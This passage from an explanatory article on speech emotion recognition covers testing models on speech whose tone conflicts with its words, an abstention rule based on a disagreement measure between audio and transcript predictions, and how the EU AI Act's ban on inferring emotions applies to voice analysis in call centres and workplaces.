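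| Submit silence | The system gives no emotion | Only a fraction of a second added to speech |
| Let the system abstain when voice and words disagree | It withholds mostly wrong answers | No |

The suite's neutral-voice test checks whether the words have the same influence in every language, so a model that ignored tone completely could pass. Developers should look at the size of the shift as well as whether the model passes.

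Tests of speech whose tone conflicts with its words can start with existing benchmarks such as EMIS, CASE and the sarcasm questions in LISTEN. They should also include human recordings, because some classifiers handle synthetic voices badly.

*Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* separates noise that changes people's judgement of the emotion from noise that doesn't, and points out that the choice of noise can change the conclusion about a model's robustness. A model should give a slightly louder recording the same label, but an added laugh or a large change in pitch may call for a new one, so people have to rate clips altered in those ways.

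For abstention, the developer needs one prediction from the sound, $p_a$, and one from the transcript, $p_t$. A simple measure of their disagreement is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e \lvert p_a(e) - p_t(e) \rvert$$

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the sound gives anger 80% and happiness 20%, while the words give anger 30% and happiness 70%, then $D$ is 0.5. The developer chooses a limit on separate data and reports both the share of clips the system answers and its accuracy on them, since a system can look very accurate by answering almost nothing.

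This rule has two weaknesses. First, an angry "It is time to get ready" has neutral words, so $D$ would be high even though the words and tone don't conflict. The system should abstain only if the words clearly suggest a different emotion. Second, if the acoustic model is a speech transformer that recognises words, its prediction will agree with the transcript too often. Hand-chosen features such as eGeMAPS would be less accurate but more independent of the words.

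Other tests fill some of the gaps. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) adds city noise as strong as the speech itself. It also calculates performance for each speaker, which can reveal people for whom a system hardly works even if its average is good. Derington and colleagues left out deliberate attacks because they assume people will use these models only where the risk is low.

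### Call centres, voice assistants and EU law

That assumption doesn't always hold. Call centres were among the first proposed uses, and Facchinetti and colleagues describe early work on using callers' emotions to prioritise voice messages and choose an agent. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority announced a fine of 250 million forints for Budapest Bank, which had used software to analyse the emotional state of people in recorded customer service calls. Voice assistants built on audio language models also receive the user's tone with every request, whether or not the developer advertises emotion recognition.

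Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes voice data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban therefore covers inferring emotions from voice but not from written text. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation.

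Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its agents are angry, with a narrow exception for training that has no effect on their assessment. The ban does not cover tracking whether customers are angry. Outside the banned settings, the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use and requires organisations to inform the people exposed to it. Detecting that somebody is shouting or whispering doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

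Whether the ban applies depends on the data a system uses, not on which evidence determines its answers. An audio language model that analyses an employee's voice is likely to fall under the ban even if its answers almost always follow the words. A classifier that receives only typed messages falls outside it, even if it infers the same emotion about the same employee. It is less clear whether the ban covers a classifier that receives only transcripts of spoken calls, because the text comes from a recording of the voice.
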